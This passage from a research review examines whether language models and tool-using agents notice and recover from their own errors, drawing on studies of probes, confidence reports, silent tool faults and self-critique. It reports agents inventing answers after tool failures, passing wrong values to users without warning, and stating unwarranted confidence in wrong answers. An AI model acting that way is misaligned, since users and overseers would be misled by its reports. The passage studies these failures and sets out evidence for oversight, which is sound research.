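Phan and colleagues then ran the same models on the original problems without planting errors. When the reasoning went wrong naturally, the final answer was almost never right. On GSM8K, the smallest R1 model reached a right answer after wrong reasoning on 1.9% of all problems, and the others did so on 0.5% or less.

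These percentages look especially low because the models seldom reasoned wrongly. When the reasoning was wrong, the final answer was right about 11% of the time for the smallest R1 model, 7% and 9% for the larger two, and 5% for Qwen3-4B. These rates are still far below those for planted mistakes. On MATH-500, two of the models had no such recoveries and the other two had one or two each.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because a planted mistake usually falls on a step they can easily redo, as Wu and colleagues also pointed out. For the same reason, a high rate of recovery from planted arithmetic mistakes is very weak evidence of how often a model will recover from its own failed reasoning.

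Arithmetic slips may also be a small share of models' mistakes. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had produced naturally, and only seven contained a miscalculation that carried through the later steps.

### The critique vector

To look for an internal sign of silent recovery, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions. Both runs ended with the right answer, but one had a planted mistake that stayed in the reasoning. They averaged the hidden states over the final answer and subtracted one average from the other:

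*critique vector* = average state after wrong reasoning − average state after right reasoning.

They then added the vector to the hidden state at one layer as the model wrote, or subtracted it to get the opposite effect. When they converted the vector into words, "Wait", "but" and "however" ranked highly for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

Adding the vector made all four models slightly better at locating mistakes in other solutions. Accuracy rose by about two points on ProcessBench and by 1.3 to 7.3 points on BIG-Bench Mistake, and subtracting the vector lowered it. In one ProcessBench problem, a man works for "an entire week" at $30 a day, and the solution pays him for five days. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model accepted this solution without the vector but rejected it with the vector, on the grounds that a week has seven days. Adding the model's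 internal representation of the word "wrong" instead had small and inconsistent effects.

Steering changed recovery as well. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted mistakes in GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. On ordinary MATH-500 problems, though, adding it changed the four models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. Phan and colleagues report a gain from 57.7% to 62.9% for Qwen3-4B on ordinary GSM8K problems, but elsewhere in the paper the same model scores 96% on that test without steering, so the gain is hard to interpret. Steering also led Qwen3-4B to reject some correct solutions.

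The vector clearly affects how critically a model reads. It is less certain that the vector represents error detection, because Phan and colleagues measured it while the model was writing an answer that contradicted its own reasoning. The vector may represent that contradiction instead, which would also explain "but" and "however". Their new probe did separate recovered from unrecovered runs when both contained a planted mistake, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. But an unrecovered answer usually agrees with the faulty reasoning and a recovered one does not, so the probe may also be detecting the contradiction. Both measurements come after the reasoning has ended, well after the mistake.

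### A signal that predicts wrong answers

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models detect their natural errors internally while expressing confidence in them. They trained probes on nine models, using the hidden states at the end of the models' solutions to 100 MATH-500 problems. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.87 on right answers and 4.55 on wrong ones.

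In one example, a farmer has 52 cows that each give five litres of milk a day. The model correctly gets 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 to find the weekly total. It rates its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe estimates the probability of an error at 0.93.

The headline figure comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. The other four probes that Yuan and colleagues tested on separate problems scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and a further analysis of 89 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B gave an AUROC of only 0.80. In that analysis, using only the hidden state after the first step gave 0.79. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model "knows" from the start whether it will succeed. A simpler reading is that the first step already shows how hard the problem is.

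Some scores may also reflect the experimental set-up. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had the highest AUROC (0.98, on the training problems) but solved only 33% of those problems, fewer than the 3-billion-parameter version. Yuan and colleagues limited each chain of thought to 512 tokens, so many of the large model's solutions may have been cut off before reaching an answer. A probe that reads the last token could easily detect this cutoff.

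### Errors or hard problems?

A score can predict wrong answers without detecting any mistake. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. A model gets the first question right nine times and the second right once. The score is 1 for every answer to the first question and 0 for every answer to the second, so it reflects only which question is harder. Its AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 answers but 0.5 for either question alone, because right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

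Zhou and colleagues found this pattern, in a milder form, in five reasoning models. They measured certainty from the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. In every model, certainty predicted which questions the model would get right better than it predicted which of several answers to the same question was right.

Yuan and colleagues tested for this by having models answer 50 problems five times each. Depending on the model, 13 to 24 of the problems received both right and wrong answers. They report the difference between the probe's average scores for wrong and right answers, divided by the spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, this figure converts to an approximate AUROC.

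| Model | Difference ÷ spread | Approximate AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 across problems to about 0.65 within them. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the probe was barely better than guessing. For the reasoning model, it gave right answers worse scores than wrong ones, although with only 14 problems this could be chance.

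A practical test gave a similar result. Yuan and colleagues generated 3, 8 or 12 answers to each problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. On average across these settings and two models, the probe's choice was right 66% of the time, compared with 65% for a random choice and 71% for the most common answer. The probes may therefore mostly detect how hard a problem is, and only weakly detect whether a particular answer is wrong.

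Problem difficulty does not fully explain the probes' results. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a probe did better than the model's own yes-or-no judgement at each of the five difficulty levels of MATH, in all three models. However, those levels come from the dataset, and problems at the same level can still differ in how hard a given model finds them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and a probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But in a second set of pairs, the probe succeeded mainly when the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier, so it may have been tracking timing.

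A probe can also pick up a model's judgement of an answer instead of whether the answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) looked at cases where the two differed and found that probes trained to detect correctness tended to follow the model's judgement. Such a probe would miss wrong answers that the model judges to be correct.

### The step where a solution fails

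The studies so far mostly read hidden states over a whole solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step that ruined it. They took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, restarted the model from many points along each one, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave three kinds of failure:

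- *Capability gap*: almost no restart succeeds, even from the beginning.
- *Near miss*: the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested.
- *Single-step failure*: restarts succeed up to a certain step, and almost none succeed after it.

Single-step failures come closest to having a moment when the model goes wrong, and the probe was poor at catching them. At a cut-off of 50%, the probe for the larger model rated 81% of them as probably right, compared with 47% of near misses. Its predicted chance of success did drop slightly at the decisive step compared with other steps at a similar position. The smaller model showed no detectable drop, but Subhnil and colleagues had far fewer cases for it.

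No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through. The rule works fairly well because decisive steps tend to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through. Combining five probes beat the rule in one of two versions. Subhnil and colleagues warn that they identified the decisive steps from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point, so some labels may be wrong and a useful signal may still exist.

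Their results also suggest that the signal is partly visible in the text. Yuan and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words of the first step scored 0.59, against 0.79 for the probe. Subhnil and colleagues gave a text classifier 11 features of the whole solution, such as how often the model checked its work or changed direction. It scored 0.77 to 0.78, against 0.81 for the probe, so most of what the probe could predict was available from the writing.

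### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their signal to improve the answers of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. One of these, using the signal to choose among several answers, barely beat choosing at random.

They also tried steering the models by subtracting the probe's "error" direction during generation. This raised accuracy by at most three points in the smaller model and four in the larger, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six points.

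Next, the experimenters asked the models to review their answers. Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy by three points in both models. When the experimenters triggered a review only for answers they knew to be wrong, which is perfect detection, accuracy rose from 60% to 61% in one model and from 70% to 71% in the other. The review repaired only about 3% of the wrong answers.

Finally, Yuan and colleagues tested whether the hidden states cause the failure by replacing those in a failing solution with ones from a correct solution to the same problem. Blending the two equally cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 0% and the larger one's from 33% to 7%. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it.

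The tests don't fully support that conclusion. Mixing the internal states of two different texts may disrupt the model, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the error signal. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15, in which case the gain would be two more correct answers, too few to show whether the subtraction worked.

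In the perfectly triggered review, the experimenters knew the answer was wrong but didn't tell the model. The prompt only told it to review its solution carefully and correct any errors, so it still had to discover that there was an error before it could find and fix it. When Tao and colleagues told models outright that their answers were wrong, the models fixed a much larger share of them, although the questions had only four options.

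### Stated confidence at the first error

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) measured confidence during the reasoning instead of at the end. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. After every step, they had to state their confidence that the step was right and that everything so far was right.

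Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that a failure would not just mean the problem was too hard. Claude Opus 5.5, given the reference solution, located the first error in each faulty attempt. This left 2,017 attempts with errors. When tested on 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, Claude found the exact step in 85.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
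|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in the first wrong step | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Errors where overall confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same for matching sound steps | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| AUROC, comparing steps at the same position | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The comparison by position matters because once a solution contains an error, every later step counts as faulty. Late steps are therefore more likely to be faulty, and the step number alone predicts faulty steps with an AUROC of about 0.7. The models' stated confidence predicted them less well than the step number did.

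The numbers are not consistent estimates either. If a model is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, it should be about 77% sure of all five. Instead, the models gave roughly the same figure for the whole solution as for the latest step. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same crowding at the top of the scale in other models of this size. The models may therefore have some information about their errors that this way of asking does not reveal, a possibility Theron also raises.

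Stated confidence can be more informative in other settings. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, on nine benchmarks, some of them agent tasks. To roughly control for difficulty, it compared attempts at questions that the same number of other models had solved. Stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74. The models were judging whole attempts, which may be easier than catching one bad step while writing it.

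### Inserting doubt

Theron then tested whether the models could use a warning if given one. Theron cut each faulty solution just after its first wrong step, replaced the model's confidence figures with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Another version kept the model's own figures and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step *k* contains an error" after them, with the correct step number.

| Faulty solutions that ended right | Confidence set to 95% | Confidence set to 10% | Sentence naming the wrong step |
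|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

Changing the number alone raised correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points. Telling the models to re-examine earlier steps whenever overall confidence fell below 50% raised the low-confidence results further, to 38.0% for Qwen, 32.5% for Llama, 9.4% for Mistral and 38.5% for Phi-4. The Phi-4 figures are the least certain because they are based on 25 solutions, compared with 80 for each other model.

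The same doubt lowered accuracy when Theron placed it after a sound step. Without the extra instruction, the share of sound solutions that ended with the right answer fell by 3.5 points for Qwen, 7.6 for Mistral, 13.0 for Llama and 18.1 for Phi-4. With the instruction, Llama's share fell by 22.8 points, from 76.2% to 53.4%.

The reason is that the models followed the confidence number, with no sign that they first judged whether the doubt was justified. Given low confidence and the instruction, Llama rechecked its work in 92.3% of continuations from faulty steps and 91.7% of those from sound steps. Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of continuations from each.

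Theron calculates the break-even precision an outside detector would need from the gains and losses, using the same form of rule as for self-review.

| Break-even precision | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 35.8% | 56.0% | 67.3% | 44.6% |
| With the instruction to re-examine | 27.7% | 58.9% | 81.4% | 20.5% |

With the instruction, a detector for Qwen could help even if only three in ten of its warnings were correct, while one for Mistral would need more than eight in ten to be correct. Phi-4's 20.5% is uncertain because the harm to its sound solutions in that condition was not statistically significant.

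The models' own drops in confidence would not meet these standards. Llama's were the most informative, occurring at 8.7% of errors and 4.1% of matching sound steps. With five sound steps for every first error, about 30% of Llama's drops would mark a real error, and Llama needs at least 56%. Checking every step also makes false alarms a bigger problem, because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm in the first five.

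### Is the problem detection or repair?

Theron concludes that self-correction fails mainly because models do not detect their errors as they write. Yuan and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that models detect their errors internally but cannot use the signal to fix them. Both studies tested repair in Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Theron |
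|---|---|---|
| Models used to test repair | Qwen2.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters | Four models, 7 to 15 billion |
| Problems | MATH-500, including ones the model may never solve | GSM8K and MATH-500 problems the model sometimes solves |
| Sign of detection | Hidden states | Confidence stated after each step |
| Where repair starts | After the complete solution | Just after the first wrong step |
| What the model is told | To review its work and correct any errors | That confidence is low, or which step is wrong |
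| Best result with perfect detection | About 3% of wrong answers repaired | 43% of faulty solutions ended right |

The two studies' detection results are compatible. Both found that stated confidence was a poor guide to errors, and Theron did not examine hidden states. A model could register something internally and still state 95% confidence. But the probes may largely measure problem difficulty, so their success does not show that a model has detected a particular mistake.

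The repair results differ mostly because Theron's models had more help. They worked on problems they were capable of solving, and the cut removed all the later steps that built on the error. The experiment also supplied the true location of the mistake, as Tyen and colleagues did in theirs.

Even so, Theron's results do not support blaming detection alone, because more than half of the faulty solutions in every model still ended wrong when the prompt named the wrong step. Theron's counts also show that ordinary attempts at the selected problems were right about 61% of the time for Qwen, 55% for Llama, 42% for Mistral and 60% for Phi-4. Every model did worse than this when it continued from a step that the prompt had identified as wrong. The comparison is rough, because faulty solutions come more often from the harder problems, but it suggests that a model that learns of an error may do better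 to discard its attempt and start again than to repair it.

Both options may fail on harder problems. More than half of the wrong solutions that Subhnil and colleagues studied came from capability gaps, so starting over would rarely have corrected them, even after a perfect warning.

Theron proposes a test that would narrow the disagreement by showing a model its own unfinished solution in a separate request, without the confidence figures, and asking whether it contains an error. If the model then recognises errors that it had rated at 95% or more, its difficulty is with checking while writing. If it still misses them, it probably cannot recognise them at all. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and none of Theron's four is a reasoning model, so the balance between detection and repair could differ in the strongest current systems.

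## 2026: noticing and recovering from faults in tool-using agents

An agent acts through *tools*, which are programs that search a database, edit a file or book a flight. This makes a missed fault more harmful. If a tool returns the wrong price and the agent doesn't notice, it may place an order based on that price, and writing a correction afterwards won't cancel the order. Recovery therefore means leaving the agent's *environment* (the files, bookings or accounts it works on) in the right state.

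Unlike a model reasoning alone, an agent with tools can also call the same tool again, or a different one, to get new evidence about whether the first result was right.

### Faults with and without an error message

An *explicit* fault comes with an error message, such as a notice that a server timed out. A *silent* fault looks like success, because the tool returns a well-formed but wrong result. Silent faults are common in real services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly wrong queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one query with a wrong result and no warning. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large.

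In an early test, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems along with wrong calculator results. GPT-3.5, answering directly, got 23% right. When it only had to accept or reject results, half of which were correct, it made the right choice 79% of the time. Here too, a model noticed more errors when asked to check than it did unprompted. A disclaimer that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it also wrote out its reasoning.

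### Four faults and four measures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing and recovery separately in agents that were partway through a task. The 24 tasks involved simulated file systems, share trading, travel booking and similar services. Six models took part, in three pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. They made 1,920 runs, some without a fault and the rest with one of four:

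- *Timeout*: the tool reports that it took too long.
- *Missing tool*: the tool is reported as unavailable.
- *Renamed parameter*: the tool rejects the call because it no longer recognises one of the inputs.
- *Wrong value*: the call succeeds, but the result is altered, for example by moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

The first three faults are explicit and the last is silent. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the run. Kraishan left out 226 runs in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

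A language model labeled whether the agent's text treated the result as a problem, without being told which runs contained a fault. Its labels matched a human coder's in 86% of 92 cases. An agent "changed plan" if its next action differed from the one that failed, and "repeated" if it then called the same tool at least three times in a row. An agent "recovered" if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.

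| | Noticed | Recovered | Repeated | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit faults overall, but only 58.8% of wrong values. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect faults, because they also reported trouble in 26.8% of fault-free runs where the call had succeeded. At these rates, if one result in 20 were silently wrong and the rest were sound, only about one in ten of their reports would be justified.

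The recovery figures should be compared with a baseline below 100%, because agents vary from run to run even without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking to 41.7% for three of the other models. Against that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan attributes this to it being the only fault that retrying can't fix. But the paper also describes later calls as working normally. If so, agents may have believed the message and not tried the tool again.

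Wrong values barely affected recovery, but an agent that read a wrong balance and passed it on to the user could still count as having recovered, because the fault changed only the tool's output and not the environment. Completion scores can also fail to reflect such errors. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), corrupted values spread in roughly one in five of the episodes where they could be traced, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed.

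### Did noticing help?

Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed a fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't, but the two groups contain different faults. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool but often failed to recover from it, while they often missed a wrong value and still ended in the expected state. The type of fault *confounds* the comparison, meaning that it affects both noticing and recovery and can hide a link between them.

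An invented example with 200 runs shows how this happens.

| | Recovered after noticing | Recovered without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Wrong value | 28 of 40 (70%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Both together | 60 of 120 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

Agents recover more often from faults they notice, by 20 points for one type of fault and 10 points for the other. The advantage disappears in the bottom row because two thirds of the noticed faults are missing tools, which are hard to recover from, while three quarters of the unnoticed faults are wrong values.

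To allow for this, Kraishan compared runs with the same type of fault and reported an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of recovery when the agent noticed the fault divided by the odds when it didn't. The odds are the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering. The ratio was 1.51, where 1 would mean no difference. If 50% of runs recovered without noticing, a ratio of 1.51 would mean that about 60% recovered after noticing.

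Results also differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking noticed 88.2% of faults and recovered in 68.3% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1 noticed 78.6% and recovered in 38.9%. Some of the apparent benefit of noticing may therefore arise because the more consistent models also notice more faults. When the model was also held fixed, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.098).

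That result leaves open whether noticing helps. The *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.95 to 1.75, so the data are compatible with no benefit or a substantial one. The recovery measure also makes a real benefit harder to detect, because even an agent that handled a fault perfectly would often end in a different state from its earlier run. An agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it would also count as not noticing.

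### Reasoning models

The reasoning models noticed less than their ordinary counterparts and changed plan more, with no reliable difference in recovery.

| Reasoning model minus ordinary model (percentage points) | Noticed | Changed plan | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All 450 matched pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

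Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps it check a result. The results could also reflect how noticing and changing plan were measured. An agent that accepts a wrong value and moves on to its next step counts as having changed plan, because it has taken a different action. Repeating the same call after a timeout counts as not changing plan, even though it is often the sensible response. A model that says little and keeps moving would therefore score low on noticing and high on changing plan without having rethought anything. Only the Qwen3 pair showed a clear difference on both measures, so the pattern may not extend to other reasoning models.

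Reasoning looks better in studies that score the final answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed on moderately wrong results from a code-running tool in 19.2% of cases with thinking and 37.9% without. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), removing the chain of thought raised the share of runs ending in a confident false answer by 8.3 percentage points.

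### Recovery when the fault is obvious

With an explicit fault, the error message does most of the noticing, so recovery rates say more about repair. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated the two difficulties with a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks, each run without a fault and with four kinds, which are explicit or silent and either clear on a retry or last. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route, or stops when there is no route left. These are the average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures:

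| | Explicit fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clears on a retry | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Lasts | 38.1% | 17.6% |

Making a temporary fault silent reduced performance by 54 points, which suggests that noticing the fault was the main obstacle in that case. Making an explicit fault permanent reduced performance by 43 points even though the agent still got an error message, so working around a known fault was nearly as large a problem as noticing a hidden one.

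Kaynar and colleagues found the same difficulty on a real file system. Every task had an alternative route to the answer, yet when the system denied permission to read a file, four agents reached the right result only 6.6% of the time. In 78.1% of cases they gave no answer or reported that the data was unavailable, which did not mislead the user. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents gave more right answers (39.5%) but also many more false ones (38.3%). One agent received half of a sales table, added it up, and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

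Across six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. The models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

Training can help with explicit faults. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, inserted failures into records of agents using tools, cut each record at the failure, and had GPT-5 write a recovery. They fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 records, including these repaired ones. When a trained agent meets an error, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies the matching remedy. The recovery rate of Gemma 3 12B rose from 23.75% to 89.68% (the abstract gives 89.86%). Without the lookup it was 61.4%, so a large part of the gain came from the lookup.

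These figures are for simulated tools, and GPT-5 both wrote the recoveries used in training and graded the results. PALADIN also starts from an error that the system has detected, so it is good evidence that agents can learn to handle a known fault but much weaker evidence that they can learn to spot a silent one.

### Stronger agents and silent faults

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest view of where recovery fails. It tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the same partly completed e-commerce tasks. At one point in each task, the record contained the right value, an explicit failure or a plausible wrong value. In the paper's example of a plausible wrong value, a tool labels someone who mostly watches local football as interested in "blockchain" because one video mentioned it. Agents could always recover by calling the original tool again, which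 would return the right value.

The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when they had the right value, 51% to 56% after an explicit failure, and 28% to 40% after a silent one. They noticed the silent fault in only 21% to 34% of runs. These rates are lower than in Kraishan's tests partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing only if it also did something about the problem.

Many agents did not check the source even after noticing a silent fault. In 57.8% of the runs where an agent noticed one, the latest value it had from the tool was still wrong. Agents that noticed and called the tool again completed 65.5% of tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed but didn't call again. Calling again may have been easier in some tasks than in others, so it may not account for the whole difference.

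Some agents lost the right answer after finding it. One worked out the correct timestamps for a broadcast and used them in its next call, then changed its definition of the "opening warm-up" and picked the wrong comment. When Zhang and colleagues added a step that made three of the models question every tool result, the models noticed more faults and called the tool again more often, but task success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

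An agent can also write the correct value and still report the wrong one. Yang, Song and colleagues examined runs in which agents passed on a wrong result from the code-running tool. In those runs, the larger Qwen3 thinking model mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and wrote the correct value 64.2% of the time. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that passed on a wrong search or code result included a warning to the user.

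In these cases the models noticed the fault but did not fix it, and inability to do the sum cannot explain why. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong results that came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. This resembles Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message, although the models also had no tool to call when the user supplied the output. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), by contrast, models sided with their own reasoning in more than half of the cases where it conflicted with a tool on mathematics problems.

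### What a warning changes

In Kraishan's tests, the two Claude models still detected about 60% of wrong values when given a general reminder to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. More specific instructions have worked better. The ToolMaze prompt, which described possible failures and ways to recover, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success after temporary silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25%.

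In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool that never returned a usable value. Requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered cut the share of responses that gave an unsupported value or a false excuse from 14.1% to 0.9%. Without this requirement, the model never gave such a response when the tool reported an error, but did in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success with the value blacked out.

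Dip and colleagues went further and told agents that a particular result had failed a check. The check adds the number of records that match a filter to the number that don't. If both counts are correct, the sum equals the total number of records. If a catalogue has 100 records and the tool ignores the filter, it returns 100 for both groups, and the check fails because the sum is 200. The table shows how often agents then gave a wrong count.

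| Wrong answers | No warning | Warning | Warning, and permission to say the count cannot be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

The open models noticed the warning. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. But they mostly still reported the number until the prompt allowed them not to. Sol acted on the warning without that permission, but it also became too cautious, and its accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8%.

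Retrying could not fix these faults, because the tool gave the same wrong count every time. Dip and colleagues therefore had the software that runs the tools withhold any count that failed the check. This cut the open models' wrong answers to 1.7%, but it also cut their right answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. In nearly all the remaining runs, the models gave no count.

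## 2022 to 2026: oversight that relies on a model checking itself

In Dip and colleagues' tests, the software that withheld suspect counts stopped most wrong answers but repaired none of them. A check can therefore be useful even when the model cannot fix the errors it finds, as long as something else acts on the result.

Suppose a model writes a program that crashes on an empty list, and then evaluates its own work. A developer could use that evaluation in three ways.

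| Use | What happens after the check | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the output | The model rewrites the program | Detection and repair |
| Reporting a problem | A person or another program decides what to do | Detection, and an accurate account of the problem |
| Supplying a training signal | Developers reward programs that the model rates highly | Judgements that rank better programs above worse ones |

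A report requires the least from the model, because someone who reads that the program crashes on an empty list can fix it without the model's help. For a revision, the model must also repair the mistake, and it can break a program that already worked. A training signal does not require the model to repair anything, but mistakes in the signal can do lasting harm because training makes a model better at whatever earns a high rating, including tricks that the rating fails to catch.

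### Spotting a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried to measure this gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary had a flaw, and to write a critique describing one. In one example, a story about a king called Steve turns out to take place in the video game Minecraft. The summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the game.

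To compare these abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers to each question and then chose between them by different methods:

- *Producing*: choose at random.
- *Judging*: choose the answer that the model rates as less likely to have a flaw.
- *Critiquing*: have the model criticise both answers, and choose the one with the less serious flaw, according to a person who reads the critiques.

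If a model picks better answers by judging than by critiquing, it has some information about flaws that it leaves out of its critiques. Both answers are to the same question, so a model cannot score well just by recognising which questions are hard, as it can in many tests of internal signals.

Models did better at judging than at critiquing on summaries and a logic puzzle, but better at critiquing on addition and reading-comprehension questions. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may recognize problems they do not state. But they also suggest that a model could judge summaries partly by style, if it learned that some writers of its training examples made more mistakes than others. Critiquing also had an advantage, because a person checked every critique, so a model could get credit for a criticism it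 was not confident about.

The model's critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. When the writer had deliberately made a flaw hard to find, people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writer considered about the same share of their criticisms valid (71% with critiques, 73% without), so the critiques did not just make people complain more. This is good evidence for using self-evaluation to report flaws, since the model helped without having to fix anything.

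The evidence for revision was weaker. Large models used critiques to improve their summaries, while small models improved little or not at all. Even for large models, Saunders and colleagues found that revision was only about as good as using roughly the same amount of computation to write several new answers and keep the one the model rated best.

### Constitutional AI: revision without accurate criticism

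Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-evaluation both to revise outputs and to supply a training signal. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful responses. The revision stage works as follows:

1. The model receives a request that is likely to draw out a harmful response, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app.
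2. A prompt asks the model how its response is harmful. It writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another prompt asks the model to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The new version advises against hacking.
4. The model repeats the critique and revision, guided each time by one of 16 principles chosen at random. The developers then train a model on the revised responses.

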